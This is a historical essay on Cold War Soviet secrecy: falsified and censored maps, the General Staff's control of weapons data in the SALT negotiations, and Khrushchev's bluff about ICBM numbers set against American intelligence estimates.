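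The General Staff, the central planning body of the armed forces, kept the accurate maps. Surveyors finished mapping the whole country at 1:100,000 in 1954. The army also made detailed city plans. *An Introduction to Soviet Military City Plans* (Davis, 2021) catalogues 1,899 verified plans, 295 of which show cities in the Soviet Union. A 1978 manual required the plans to provide "accurate targeting information" and to let users read off coordinates and heights quickly. Every plan was secret. Aivars Beldavs, who used such maps as a Soviet soldier in East Germany in the 1980s, told Miller that soldiers had to sign for them and return the pieces if one was destroyed.

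Even classified Soviet maps hid some of the country's own air bases from the people cleared to use them. Gentile compared a classified army map of 1975 with a satellite image of Lociki, an air base outside the Latvian city of Daugavpils. The map, at 1:50,000, shows neither the base nor the populated area beside it. The landscape is correct up to a main road and false beyond it. A secret 1974 plan of Tartu in Estonia shows an empty plain in place of the city's air base. Yet the army's plan of Uppsala in Sweden, drawn two years later at the same scale, includes the airfield there.

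Gentile suggests that the army may have left out the bases to confuse an enemy who obtained a map. The omissions also kept the information from Soviet officers who did not need it, as the 1927 need-to-know rule required.

Civilian officials had even less to work with. A city's master plan usually existed in only one or two copies, and planners who wanted a building approved had to copy the relevant part by hand. Census officials used special maps that showed only streets and house numbers.

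Western map-makers sometimes left things out as well. British maps left the Chatham dockyards, where the Royal Navy built submarines, blank, although a British driver could still find his way to the town. A Soviet map of 1984 showed the docks.

### An inspection at Lociki

If a treaty signed in the early 1970s had allowed foreign inspectors into the air base at Lociki, they would first have needed an accurate map. A tourist map would have been useless, and the army's map was secret. Any Soviet official who disclosed information from such a map, even the correct position of a road, risked up to eight years in prison. Even the army's 1975 edition showed open country where the runway was.

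The Soviet note of July 1966 closed all of Latvia to foreigners except Riga and two coastal towns, so inspectors would have needed an exemption to visit Daugavpils. They would also have needed a permitted route. The American embassy once tested these rules by asking for a flight from Leningrad to Tallinn, and Soviet officials replied that only tourists travelling with Intourist, the state travel agency, could use it. Even with an exemption, the inspectors would have had to register their journey two working days ahead, which is much longer than aircraft need to leave a base.

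The inspectors would also have wanted aerial photographs to make sure that they were at the right airfield and that their hosts had shown them all of it. They could not have taken their own, since Moscow had restricted photography by foreigners since February 1954 and had rejected foreign survey flights in 1955. The Soviet Union had plenty. The CIA's 1957 paper *Soviet Capabilities in Geodesy Through 1967* describes 12 GUGK establishments for aerial photography and surveying and a central archive for all the data. But releasing a picture of Lociki would have meant showing foreigners a base that the General Staff had hidden from its own officers.

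The government could have waived all these rules for one visit, but the inspectors would still have learned the true position of at least one point in Latvia. Foreign analysts could then have used that point to start correcting the public maps around it.

### What coordinates were worth

Such a point was valuable in the 1950s. A bomber crew could search for a target by eye or radar once the aircraft was close, but a ballistic missile's crew had to set its course before launch. If the coordinates were wrong by five kilometres, the missile would land about five kilometres from the target.

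The United States had few good coordinates for the Soviet interior. According to Terechow's *The Soviet Atlas as a Source*, a CIA article from the 1960s, American intelligence had to reproduce a borrowed copy of a Soviet atlas during the Second World War because only two copies had reached the country. Terechow adds that Soviet censors had censored the main maps but overlooked the more detailed insets. He rated the later Soviet atlases among the best in the world, but thought it "somewhat precarious" to take exact coordinates from them. The most detailed maps in the national atlas were at 1:3,000,000. One millimetre on these maps represents three kilometres on the ground, so even an unfalsified map would have left an error of a kilometre or more.

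Even with an accurate stolen Soviet map, an American planner would have known less exactly where a base lay in relation to an American launch site than in relation to Soviet towns. The CIA's *Basic Elements of the Geodetic Problem* explains that surveyors fix positions by measuring outward from a chosen starting point. If two countries start from different points, someone has to work out how their grids fit together before a position on one can be used on the other.

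A map error of a kilometre or two hardly matters when a hydrogen bomb is aimed at a city, but it matters much more when the target is a runway, and more still when it is a missile in a concrete shelter. False maps and closed districts therefore protected Soviet weapons better than they protected Soviet cities. They were most useful while the country had few long-range weapons and could not risk losing them, so in the 1950s fear of a first strike and ordinary secrecy both gave Moscow a reason to hide its geography.

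The falsification was fairly easy to detect. In the 1960s Theodore Shabad, editor of the journal Soviet Geography, compared new Soviet atlases with old maps and found, according to the Los Angeles Times, that some cities and rivers had moved by as much as 200 miles. Terechow wrote that when a Siberian town disappeared from a new atlas, experienced analysts knew that carelessness was seldom the reason and began to look for uranium or nuclear scientists there.

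### Why it lasted until 1988

American satellites began to photograph the Soviet Union in 1960. Analysts who knew a satellite's position and the direction of its camera could calculate the location of anything in a picture without a Soviet map, so false maps gave less protection as cameras and tracking improved. Satellites could not easily show how much weight a bridge could bear or what a factory made. Those facts were still worth hiding, but moving a river on a tourist map did not hide them. Soviet map-makers went to great trouble to collect such details about foreign cities.

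The General Staff knew what satellites could do, because it used them to map other countries. Davis knows of fewer than 200 city plans made before 1970, but by the end of the 1970s he counts 150 to 170 a year. He attributes the increase to a Soviet mapping satellite launched in December 1971, though output had begun to rise the year before.

Yet according to Postnikov, the mapping service added random errors to the public base map in the 1970s. By then the Soviet Union had reached parity, and American satellites had been overhead for a decade or more. If the government had falsified maps mainly to protect a weak force from American attack, it should have been losing interest. The new distortions may have had some use against China, which had fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969 and had no photographic satellites until the mid-1970s. But the threat from China can hardly explain why maps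 of Moscow showed the wrong house numbers.

A better explanation is that nobody with the power to stop the falsification had much reason to. The army had its own maps, and engineers had maps good enough for building. Tourists and ordinary citizens bore the consequences, but they could only complain. An official who corrected a map would be disclosing a secret, and he risked nothing by leaving it wrong. The work had also become routine. A former map guard wrote to a Soviet newspaper that for 20 years a commission had come twice a year to check his stacks of secret maps page by page, a job he called exhausting and useless.

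Yashchenko said in 1988 that such secrecy had "lost all sense" in the age of satellites. It had been mostly pointless well before then, but, as the Los Angeles Times' *New Direction for Glasnost* reports, he could publish accurate maps only after the government lifted the secrecy directives. Gorbachev's policy of openness explains the timing, since neither the satellites nor the military balance had changed much in the years just before.

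Even then the old practice did not stop at once. In 1991 Seversk was still missing from the army's own 1:200,000 map. Ten years later Gentile tried to post a tourist map of Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan, to Sweden. The map was on open sale, but he had corrected some of the bus routes by hand. Customs officers stopped the parcel and called him in to explain the corrections in front of two Kazakh security service agents.

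## The military's monopoly of weapons data

Soviet officers cleared to use secret maps found some of their own air bases missing from them. Even fewer people knew how many missiles the country had or how well they worked. The General Staff held those figures and shared few of them with the diplomats negotiating over the missiles. This gave the military unusual power over inspection, because the government could not judge what foreign inspectors would learn at a base without knowing what was there.

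### What the diplomats knew

Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington from 1962 to 1986, told a conference of former American and Soviet officials in May 1994 that the Foreign Ministry did not discuss when or how the Soviet Union might use nuclear weapons. "All we knew about nuclear war we knew from American sources," he said (Savranskaya and Welch, 1994, *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*, conference transcript). He did not know how powerful Soviet missiles were, or whether they could have destroyed the American forces in a first strike.

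In a part of the second day's transcript held by the National Security Archive, Dobrynin gave the example of the Backfire, a Soviet bomber in dispute in the SALT II talks. He had seen one only in a photograph in an American magazine. He once asked Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, why the negotiators could not visit a factory or an airfield to see the bombers they were bargaining over, the kind of visit that American inspectors wanted. It was impossible because the bombers were top secret. The diplomats did not even know the aircraft's Soviet name, Tu-22M, so Dobrynin wrote "Backfire" in his telegrams to Moscow.

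Dobrynin told these stories to an audience that laughed at them, and a retired diplomat has an interest in blaming the soldiers. He also allowed for exceptions, saying he thought the KGB knew everything and that friends there and in the General Staff told him things one at a time, asking him not to reveal the source. But two Soviet generals at the same table had also described a closed society, and Tsypkin (1990), in *Glasnost and Secrecy in the Soviet Military*, cites a similar complaint from inside the KGB. In a 1988 article, Vladimir Rubanov, a department head at a KGB research institute, wrote that excessive secrecy kept Soviet diplomats from getting the data they needed to answer Western critics.

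Tsypkin traces the officers' silence partly to Stalin's purge of the late 1930s, when the police accused tens of thousands of them of spying for foreign powers. During the war, even official contact with Allied officers could bring a man under suspicion. Later generations learned to disclose nothing to protect themselves. They also kept silent because secrecy hid mismanagement, favouritism in promotions and the gap between the living conditions of the high command and those of most officers. The General Staff also ran the military censorship, and until August 1990 the Soviet press could print nothing about the armed forces without its censors' approval.

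### A general's request

The best-known story about this monopoly comes from the start of the SALT talks in 1969. At a formal session, Vladimir Semenov, the deputy foreign minister who led the Soviet delegation, became confused about whether the American Minuteman missile or the Soviet SS-9 was larger, though the SS-9 was far larger. Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior soldier in the delegation, broke with Soviet custom by interrupting to correct him. According to *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger* (Allison, 1974), Ogarkov then urged an American delegate to stop talking so specifically about Soviet weapons, because "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues".

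The request makes little sense as a security measure. The Americans already knew how big the SS-9 was, so silence could only have kept the information from Soviet officials, including Semenov. Ogarkov may also have wanted to spare his chief another embarrassment.

The story is second-hand. Graham Allison, an American political scientist, was not one of the delegates, and he published it more than four years after the talks began. He describes the person who heard the request only as "a ranking American delegate". The obvious candidate is General Royal Allison, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, but that is a guess. Without a first-hand account, the exact words attributed to Ogarkov are weak evidence.

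Other evidence makes the story plausible. *Ambassador Raymond L. Garthoff* (Garthoff, 1998), an oral history by the American delegation's executive secretary, records that Semenov would not hold the exploratory talks that his counterpart, Gerard Smith, wanted. He sent two of his people to meet Garthoff instead, which let him avoid subjects he knew little about and disown whatever they said. A declassified American account from the National Security Archive (1973) describes Ogarkov taking a military subject, apparently the launching of missiles on warning of an attack, out of the formal sessions. He advised Semenov not to answer a statement by Smith until the next meeting, and later complained privately to General Allison that the Americans had raised the question. Ogarkov said that Allison, as a military man, should have known the answer.

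In WGBH's *The SALT I negotiations*, a Soviet participant says that both delegations discussed the key security problems candidly. This need not contradict the Ogarkov story. Dobrynin thought that the diplomats, officers and KGB men made a very good team abroad, but that they did not work together in the same way at home. He added that the officers did not always tell the diplomats the whole story, and perhaps did not know it themselves.

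### American figures and American names

According to Dobrynin, the Soviet side never volunteered a figure for its own nuclear weapons in all the years of talks. It waited for the Americans to give their estimate, then accepted it or adjusted it slightly. This helped the General Staff, because each estimate showed how much American intelligence had found out. But it made the bargaining crude. Dobrynin told Savranskaya and Welch's conference that the diplomats counted missiles, saw that the Americans had more, and refused to move until the numbers were level. His instructions told him which points not to concede but didn't explain what Moscow was interested in, so he sometimes questioned the Americans to find out.

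Soviet negotiators could also protect military plans by leaving terms undefined. In SALT I they refused to define a "heavy" missile precisely, and the agreement stayed vague about how far the Soviet Union could enlarge the silos of the smaller SS-11.

The Americans had to guess at Soviet thinking as well as Soviet numbers. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, told the conference he had feared that in a severe crisis a Soviet military planner might persuade the political leaders that a first strike could destroy all the American land-based missiles and bombers. Brown always found this hard to believe, but felt he had to consider it. His fear was more reasonable because few Soviet civilians had the figures to dispute such a briefing.

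Dobrynin's "not a single time" is too strong. SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, came with an agreed data base in which each government stated the number of its own missile launchers and heavy bombers. Semenov is said to have remarked that by handing over such figures the Soviet side had undone 400 years of Russian history. The story is an anecdote, but it fits the general practice of secrecy. Soviet officials found the disclosure remarkable even though it did little military harm, since the figures mostly confirmed what the United States had already counted by satellite.

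Soldiers were harder to count from space. At the Vienna talks on cutting forces in central Europe, which began in 1973, the two alliances never agreed on how many troops the Warsaw Pact had there. Western estimates were well above the Eastern figures. Tsypkin reports a later case in which a count was wrong although no one had invented a number. The Soviet Defence Ministry left the civilian employees of its forces in Germany out of the Warsaw Pact total because, it said, they received no military training. In fact, all of them, including the women, had to take part in such training. Tsypkin thinks little was at stake in this case, which makes habit a likelier cause than fear of what the true number would show.

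Soviet defence spending figures were also unreliable. Tsypkin finds that even the corrected budget Gorbachev announced in 1989 left out military training for boys below draft age and compulsory reserve-officer courses at hundreds of colleges. It probably also left out much of the cost of the command posts and shelters built for the leadership to use in a nuclear war. The new parliamentary committee on defence could have asked for the missing items, but defence-industry executives, senior officers, KGB men and party officials dominated it.

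### The Five

From about 1969 Soviet arms control positions went through an interagency group known as "the Five". Its members were the party's Central Committee, the Defence Ministry, the Foreign Ministry, the KGB and the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated the defence industry. CNA (2024), an American research organisation, distinguishes a "Big Five" of senior decision-makers from a "Little Five" that coordinated the agencies' work. The Little Five prepared a position, the agency heads agreed on it, and the Politburo gave final approval.

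The Foreign Ministry was the only member whose main business was dealing with other countries. The Defence Ministry and the Military-Industrial Commission represented the people who operated and built the weapons. The KGB supplied intelligence about the Americans, but it also enforced Soviet secrecy. It would have to watch every foreign inspector, and it had a say in whether to admit any.

However, the KGB could not have opened the files by itself. Tsypkin reports, from a Soviet review of secrecy in the late 1980s, that the KGB enforced the protection of secrets but did not always decide what was secret. The industrial ministries did that, usually by accepting lower managers' recommendations, and they mostly ignored the rules for declassifying old material. Nobody was responsible for secrecy policy as a whole. A member of the Five who wanted to release a fact would have had to persuade the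 office that controlled it.

Dobrynin thought the Five did the diplomats "a great service", presumably because it put them in the same room as the soldiers, though not as equals. Georgy Kornienko, a senior Foreign Ministry official who took part, knew a little more than his colleagues, but Dobrynin still considered his knowledge shaky. When Dobrynin joined such discussions as a party secretary, he recalled in the National Security Archive transcript, "the military just impressed on us that they had all the knowledge". The civilians' job was to talk about relations with Washington. He seems to combine two periods, since he became a party secretary in 1986 but mentions the Carter administration, which left office in 1981. His complaint may apply to both periods or only to one.

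In a draft disarmament convention of February 1928, Soviet diplomats proposed keeping soldiers out of verification altogether. Kokeyev and Androsov write that it would have barred retired professional servicemen and officials of the army, naval and air ministries from the bodies that checked compliance. Half a century later, only Soviet officers knew what weapons there were to check.

### How the monopoly became a veto

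The General Staff could in effect veto inspection, though no rule gave it that power, because only it could answer certain questions. If the United States had proposed in 1975 to visit missile bases ten times a year, the Foreign Ministry would have had to ask the General Staff which bases the Americans might choose, what they would see there and how much of it their satellites had already photographed. If the officers had replied that the visits would endanger the missiles, the diplomats could not have told whether the danger was real or an excuse.

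Dobrynin said diplomats were just as helpless in ordinary bargaining. If General Detinov said that a treaty should ban a certain missile, or that one missile was worth five of another, a diplomat had no argument to offer against him. Dobrynin thought the military had good intentions. He said that Marshal Grechko, the defence minister until 1976, opposed giving up anything because of what he had learned in the Second World War. An officer might sincerely believe that inspection was dangerous, but nobody outside the military could check whether he was right.

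The officers had facts that the people who could offer inspection lacked, but they had little to gain from arguing for inspection and stood to lose by sharing what they knew. An inspector's report would have given Soviet civilians a second source of information about their own forces, and it might have exposed the mismanagement that secrecy concealed. It was also safer for an officer, as for a factory clerk classifying a report, to call a fact dangerous than harmless.

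A government can refuse inspection to hide weakness only if somebody in it knows about the weakness. Soviet diplomats often did not know, so they could have defended a refusal in the same words whether it protected a weak force or a strong one. Their speeches are therefore poor evidence for either explanation of the refusals, and their ignorance does not show that the General Staff had no weakness to hide.

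The argument for a veto rests mainly on who had access to information. The clearest recorded refusal by a soldier concerned a limit on weapons rather than an inspection. Time's *The Summit's Good Soldiers* reports that at the 1988 Moscow summit, one of Gorbachev's civilian aides asked Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, to put aside the dispute over sea-launched cruise missiles so that a treaty on strategic weapons could go ahead that year. Akhromeyev answered "Nyet!", but he was refusing an aide at a state dinner, which is much easier than refusing the General Secretary.

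### When political leaders overruled the soldiers

Soviet leaders could overrule the military when they cared enough. After visiting America in 1959, Khrushchev cut the armed forces by 1.2 million men, although commanders and the arms industry objected. Time's *Breaking with Moscow*, an extract from the memoir of the Soviet diplomat Arkady Shevchenko, repeats a navy captain's account of officers weeping in Leningrad as workers cut up nearly finished cruisers and destroyers for scrap. Shevchenko thought the cuts hurt Khrushchev badly in the long run.

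Political leaders could also suddenly drop a military argument. Shevchenko once asked Gromyko how to explain a step that Moscow had recently rejected as disadvantageous to the country. Gromyko replied that no explanation was necessary because the point was the political effect.

Some refusals had little to do with the General Staff. In March 1977 Moscow harshly rejected an American proposal for deep cuts in missiles. Dobrynin gave political reasons for this. Carter had moved away from the terms Brezhnev had agreed with President Ford at Vladivostok in 1974, and had sent a message to the dissident Andrei Sakharov, whom Brezhnev considered an enemy of the regime. Gromyko later accepted that not answering the proposal had been a mistake.

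In the second half of the 1980s, Rowny, an American arms negotiator, found the Soviet team in Geneva as obstinate as ever. Secretary of State George Shultz and the new Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had to override it. Gorbachev overruled the military on inspection itself.

These cases show that the military had no absolute veto, but a leader could overrule it more easily on some subjects than on others. Khrushchev could order a cut of 1.2 million men without knowing where each regiment was. An inspection agreement has to specify the sites, which buildings inspectors may enter and what they may measure, and the officers who opposed inspection would have had to supply those details. A leader had to want inspection badly enough to force them to do so, and he had little need to while SALT relied on satellites. The Five also dates from the SALT years, so it cannot explain why Stalin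 and Khrushchev refused inspection before 1969.

The military kept control of the facts even after it was overruled. Tsypkin notes that when Moscow began to admit past deceptions, the admissions came from civilians and never from the military command. For years the Soviet government had denied that a large radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Shevardnadze acknowledged the violation in October 1989, while the high command avoided the subject or argued against admitting it. That May, while the INF inspections were under way, the Defence Ministry's newspaper had included them in an article about American intelligence gathering titled "Perestroika, Glasnost' ... Espionage".

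## Khrushchev's missile claims and the real force

Few people in Moscow and nobody abroad knew how many long-range weapons the Soviet Union had, so Khrushchev could claim almost any number. Until the autumn of 1961, the country had about half a dozen missiles that could reach the United States, while American forecasters predicted hundreds. His bluff is among the best evidence that Soviet leaders had a weakness to hide.

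### Ten bombers over Moscow

The first overestimate concerned the M-4, a four-engined jet bomber that Western governments called the Bison and that looked about as capable as the American B-52. At the Aviation Day display in 1955, observers thought they saw at least 20 of them. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the air force had apparently flown the same 10 aircraft past the reviewing stand in different formations, and those 10 were probably all it had. Because an air force never gets all its aircraft into the air on one day, analysts took 20 in flight to mean up to 40 in service, four times the probable total.

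The display was convincing because American analysts already expected the Soviet Union to mass-produce jet bombers by the end of the decade. In a March 1956 estimate, they reasoned that Soviet leaders would want to be able to destroy American nuclear forces, and would build many bombers because they would have to rely mainly on aircraft until their missiles were ready. The analysts acknowledged that the Soviet Union might concentrate on missiles instead, and by the late 1950s it had. It built fewer than 100 Bisons. By 1958 better analysis, helped by the first photographs from the U-2 spy plane, had brought the bomber estimates close to the truth.

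### From one rocket to a production line

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced the successful test of an ICBM, and a few weeks later the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Both launches used the same type of rocket, according to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021). Soviet engineers called it the R-7 and American analysts called it the SS-6. Foreigners could confirm for themselves that Sputnik was in orbit. The launch showed that the Soviet Union had a rocket powerful enough to reach America, but not how many it had.

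In November 1957 Khrushchev told the American newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst Jr. that the Soviet Union had "the absolute weapon" and could launch ten or twenty satellites the next day if necessary, simply by replacing warheads with instruments. When one of Hearst's companions asked whether the missiles were already aimed at American bases, Khrushchev said that was a question for the General Staff.

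The CIA study *Khrushchev on Nuclear Strategy* (Gallagher and Southard, 1960) collected his statements over the next two years. On 5 February 1959 he told a party congress that the country had organised "serial production" of ICBMs. On 14 January 1960 he told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that the country was several years ahead of others in mass-producing them. The term "serial production" suited a bluff because it applies even to a factory that finishes one missile a month. A CIA paper of June 1959 accepted the claim of serial production as fact.

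Nikita Khrushchev's most famous line was that the Soviet Union was producing missiles "like sausages". In *The Cold War Through the Looking Glass*, his son Sergei recalls asking him how he could say this when the country had no more than half a dozen intercontinental missiles. Khrushchev laughed and said the number did not matter because they were not planning to start a war. "The main thing is that Americans think we have enough" to strike back hard, he said. Sergei, an engineer who worked on missiles, wrote this decades later and plainly admired his father. Nobody else can confirm the conversation, but Sergei's figure is close to the later American count.

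Gallagher and Southard found that Khrushchev never claimed enough of an advantage to guarantee victory in a general war, and that he usually described the two sides as roughly equal. In June 1959 he told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador to Moscow, that if the Soviet Union spent 30 billion roubles on missiles over five or six years, it could destroy every industrial centre in the United States and Europe. Taken literally, this meant that it could not yet do so. Gallagher and Southard correctly read the remark as a sign that he was not rushing to build a force for a surprise attack. Yet their study, dated five days after his speech to the Supreme Soviet, begins with "the rapid growth of Soviet ICBM capabilities", when the Soviet Union had few ICBMs in service, if any.

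### Threats over Berlin

In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept a German peace treaty on Soviet terms, which would have ended their rights in West Berlin. On 1 December he warned Senator Hubert Humphrey that if American tanks tried to break through to the city, the Soviets would respond with tanks and rockets, and that the rockets could be fired from the Soviet Union. He told Harriman the following June that the tanks "would burn", and that a single bomb was enough for Bonn and the Ruhr.

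The Soviet Union had the missiles to back its threats to Europe. By September 1961 American intelligence estimated that it had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets. The columnist Walter Lippmann, who interviewed Khrushchev in October 1958, concluded that Khrushchev's confidence rested on these shorter-range weapons. Nothing Khrushchev said implied that his long-range missiles had broken the stalemate with the United States. His bluff was to persuade Americans that a war over Berlin would also bring a large missile attack on their own cities.

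It did not win him Berlin. NATO held together, the deadline passed, and the Western garrisons stayed.

In the party congress speech Khrushchev also complained that American generals were saying the Soviet Union still had few intercontinental rockets. He warned that a government that believed its adversary could not strike its territory might be tempted "to use this propitious moment for starting a war". He was defending the boast about serial production, and his argument suggests he feared what would happen if nobody believed it. An inspector's report could have raised the same doubts as the generals' remarks.

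### Claims, estimates and launchers

American intelligence agencies recorded their joint judgements in National Intelligence Estimates, many of which the government has since declassified. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, compares several of these estimates with the launcher counts American analysts later settled on after studying the whole Soviet programme of the 1960s. The forecast from late 1957 comes from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. From 1959 the estimates count launchers instead of missiles, since a missile cannot be fired without a launcher.

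| Year | Khrushchev's claim | American estimate | Real ICBM launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | The ICBM is "the absolute weapon" | 100 missiles by 1960 | None, still testing |
| 1958 | Soviet missiles can deliver nuclear bombs anywhere | 20 to 30 more test flights by July 1959 | None, still testing |
| 1959 | Serial production has begun | 10 launchers by 1 January 1960 | None by the end of the year |
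| 1960 | Several years ahead in mass production | February: 35 by mid-year. August: about 10 in place | 4 in mid-year |
| 1961 | Nuclear parity with the United States | June: 50 to 100. September: 10 to 25 | 4 in mid-year |
| 1962 | A "global missile" that no defence can stop | 100 to 200 by mid-year, forecast in June 1961 | 38 in mid-year |

The figures for the real force are also American estimates, though they rest on much better evidence than those made at the time. Sergei Khrushchev gives six deployed missiles for June 1961, while the CIA history gives four launchers. The two counts may differ only in whether they include the pads at the test range, which could have fired missiles in an emergency.

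The forecasts for mid-1961 were the least accurate. In February 1960 the agencies expected 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by then, at least 35 times the real number.

### Why the R-7 was a poor weapon

The R-7 was an excellent space rocket. It weighed about 500,000 pounds and could carry a warhead of about 6,000 pounds from one continent to another. But it burned its fuel with liquid oxygen, which starts to evaporate as soon as it is in the tank, so a crew could not keep the rocket fuelled for long. The crew had to begin fuelling when the launch order came, and the rocket stood in the open for the hours this took.

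In a passage of his memoirs published by Time, Khrushchev writes that the rocket's launching pad looked like "a huge tabletop" that reconnaissance planes or satellites could easily find. His talks with Sergei Korolyov, the rocket's designer, made him worry that an enemy would destroy the rocket before it could leave the ground.

An American ICBM would have reached the Soviet Union in about half an hour. Soviet crews needed several hours to prepare an R-7 for launch, so they could not have waited to start until an attack was on its way. The R-7 was most useful for a first strike, but four of them could not have disarmed the United States, which had hundreds of bombers. It was even less useful for retaliation, because an attacker would have needed to destroy only a handful of large, fixed targets at known locations.

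Each launching site also needed enormous support facilities. Soviet builders appear to have started a site at Polyarnyy Ural in the far north and abandoned it during 1959. The main operational site was at Plesetsk. American analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few R-7s and wait for a smaller missile. If that is right, Khrushchev announced serial production some months after deciding not to field the missile in large numbers.

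Having worked in a coal mine and supervised the building of the Moscow Metro, Khrushchev suggested protecting missiles by putting them in covered shafts. His engineers told him it would not work. A year or more later, his son read in an American journal that the United States was digging such silos, and Khrushchev ordered his engineers to start. He thought they finished the conversion to silos only after he had lost power in 1964.

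The smaller missile, the R-16 or SS-7, was meant to end Soviet inferiority. It used storable liquid fuel and needed far less ground equipment. On 24 October 1960 an R-16 exploded on the pad at the test range, killing Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces, and many officials and technicians. Moscow kept the explosion secret, and Moscow Radio announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash. CIA analysts noticed an unusual number of flights to the range and a three-month halt in testing, but they needed months to piece together what had happened.

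### Why nobody could refute him

American radars and listening posts could follow test flights, so analysts in Washington had a fair idea of how the R-7 performed. They did not know how many the Soviet Union had deployed. In an annex to a June 1961 estimate, the CIA (1961) acknowledged that judgements of current missile strength relied heavily on indirect evidence and that the trends were "at best only dimly seen".

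Intelligence analysts had evidence that could support opposite conclusions. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft found that the Soviet Union had carried out only 15 missile tests since the previous November, rather than the 20 to 30 the panel had expected. It concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace. But the panel, like the rest of the intelligence community, also reasoned that nobody would keep testing a missile without meaning to deploy it. That assumption was the main error in the February 1960 estimate. Analysts had no way of learning that Moscow had decided to limit deployment.

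The CIA looked for the missing missiles by working out what they would require, using American contractors' accounts of the labour and equipment their own missile sites needed. By that standard, a Soviet force of 500 missiles would have taken up to half a million construction workers and many factories, yet no sign of such an effort appeared. The US Air Force kept its own list of suspected launch sites. When other agencies finally obtained it in 1960, they sorted about 95 places into categories and found one confirmed site, the test range, and four possible ones.

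A search for missile sites would have settled the matter in an open country, but the Soviet Union had hidden whole cities. Air Force officers could answer that American intelligence had missed the sites, and U-2 aircraft had photographed too little of the country to prove them wrong. As late as June 1961, the National Intelligence Estimate attributed the lack of evidence either to poor American coverage and good Soviet security or to a small number of missiles.

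Given this gap in the evidence, the estimates partly reflected institutional interests. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records that in 1960 the CIA had predicted 150 launchers for mid-1961, the Air Force 200, and the Army and Navy 50. The Air Force, which owned the long-range bombers and all the American ICBMs, had the most to gain from a large Soviet threat, and the Army and Navy competed with it for money. The estimate of August 1960 had 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the short-term interests of the services. The Army and Navy's figure was about 12 times too high but still the closest to the truth, which may owe as much to their budgets as to their judgement.

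Officials also disagreed about what an estimate should measure. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because analysts now judged what Moscow intended to build rather than what it could build. His critics suspected that he had made the gap disappear by changing the measure. On 29 January the director of the CIA, Allen Dulles, tried to explain to a hostile Senate hearing chaired by Lyndon Johnson that the evidence had changed as well. The missile gap was a strong campaign issue for presidential candidates, including Senator John Kennedy, and the Eisenhower administration could not publish U-2 photographs to answer them. American secrecy therefore also protected Khrushchev's claims from scrutiny by the American public.

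### How the bluff ended

The argument over Soviet missiles led to the U-2 flight of 1 May 1960. The pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was to photograph the test range and suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Parkinson and Potter believe that his pictures would have identified the launch facilities at both places. A Soviet missile shot down his plane over Sverdlovsk, and the United States stopped flying U-2s over the Soviet Union.

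That left the Corona satellite programme, publicly called Discoverer, which returned film to earth in capsules but for months had produced nothing usable. A test flight succeeded on 10 August 1960, and a week later Discoverer XIV went up with a camera and 20 pounds of film. Its photographs were less sharp than those from a U-2 but covered far more of the Soviet Union. They showed no direct evidence of ICBM deployment, but a satellite launched in December photographed an ICBM site for the first time.

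Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told American and British officers in April 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted the world to believe in a tremendous ICBM programme when it was practically non-existent. He added that a one-party state could devote its whole economy to missiles and would eventually have many. His word alone was not enough to overturn the estimates, but it made analysts more willing to believe that the missile sites they could not find did not exist.

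In June and July 1961 Corona photographed two ICBM complexes clearly enough to identify them. Analysts could now see what a Soviet site looked like from above and search for others like it. They also found no such complexes at many previously suspected sites. Hyland's panel met again in early September and concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 operational launching pads.

On 21 September the agencies issued a new National Intelligence Estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (State Department, Office of the Historian, 1961). They cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. They judged that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength", while most of the Soviet Union's power to hit the United States lay in bombers and submarines. The ICBMs could still devastate some American cities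 but posed only a limited threat to American nuclear forces. The agencies predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The Air Force dissented again, estimating that about 50 launchers were already in place.

Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had spent years warning of the missile gap, revealed the main finding in the Washington Post. The government made its own statement on 21 October, in a speech by Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, to businessmen in Virginia. He said that the American nuclear forces left after a Soviet surprise attack would be at least as powerful as the forces the Soviet Union could use in that attack. He did not mention the satellites, but he made it clear that Washington no longer took Soviet boasts at face value. Khrushchev now knew that the Americans knew his missile claims were false.

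### What he gained and what it cost

Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush of the RAND Corporation gave the classic account of these years in *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (1966). Working mainly from public statements, they argued that Soviet leaders had persistently deceived the West about their missiles to win political concessions. The declassified estimates and the Khrushchev family's recollections support the charge of deception but give more weight to defensive motives. Khrushchev wanted to discourage an American attack while he saved money on conventional forces, and to make Washington treat the Soviet Union as an equal. He could also have wanted concessions over Berlin, and his son had good reason to stress the more peaceful aim.

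The bluff won few concessions. Sergei Khrushchev credits an earlier one with ending the Suez war of 1956, when Moscow threatened Britain and France while it had only one type of nuclear missile in production. But heavy American financial pressure on Britain in the same days is a likelier reason for its retreat. The best case for the bluff's success is the Vienna summit of June 1961, where, by Sergei's account, Khrushchev and Kennedy agreed that nuclear parity existed, although Sergei's own figures give the United States almost ten times as many nuclear warheads at the time.

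Whether the bluff prevented an attack is impossible to say, because nobody has shown that Washington would otherwise have launched one.

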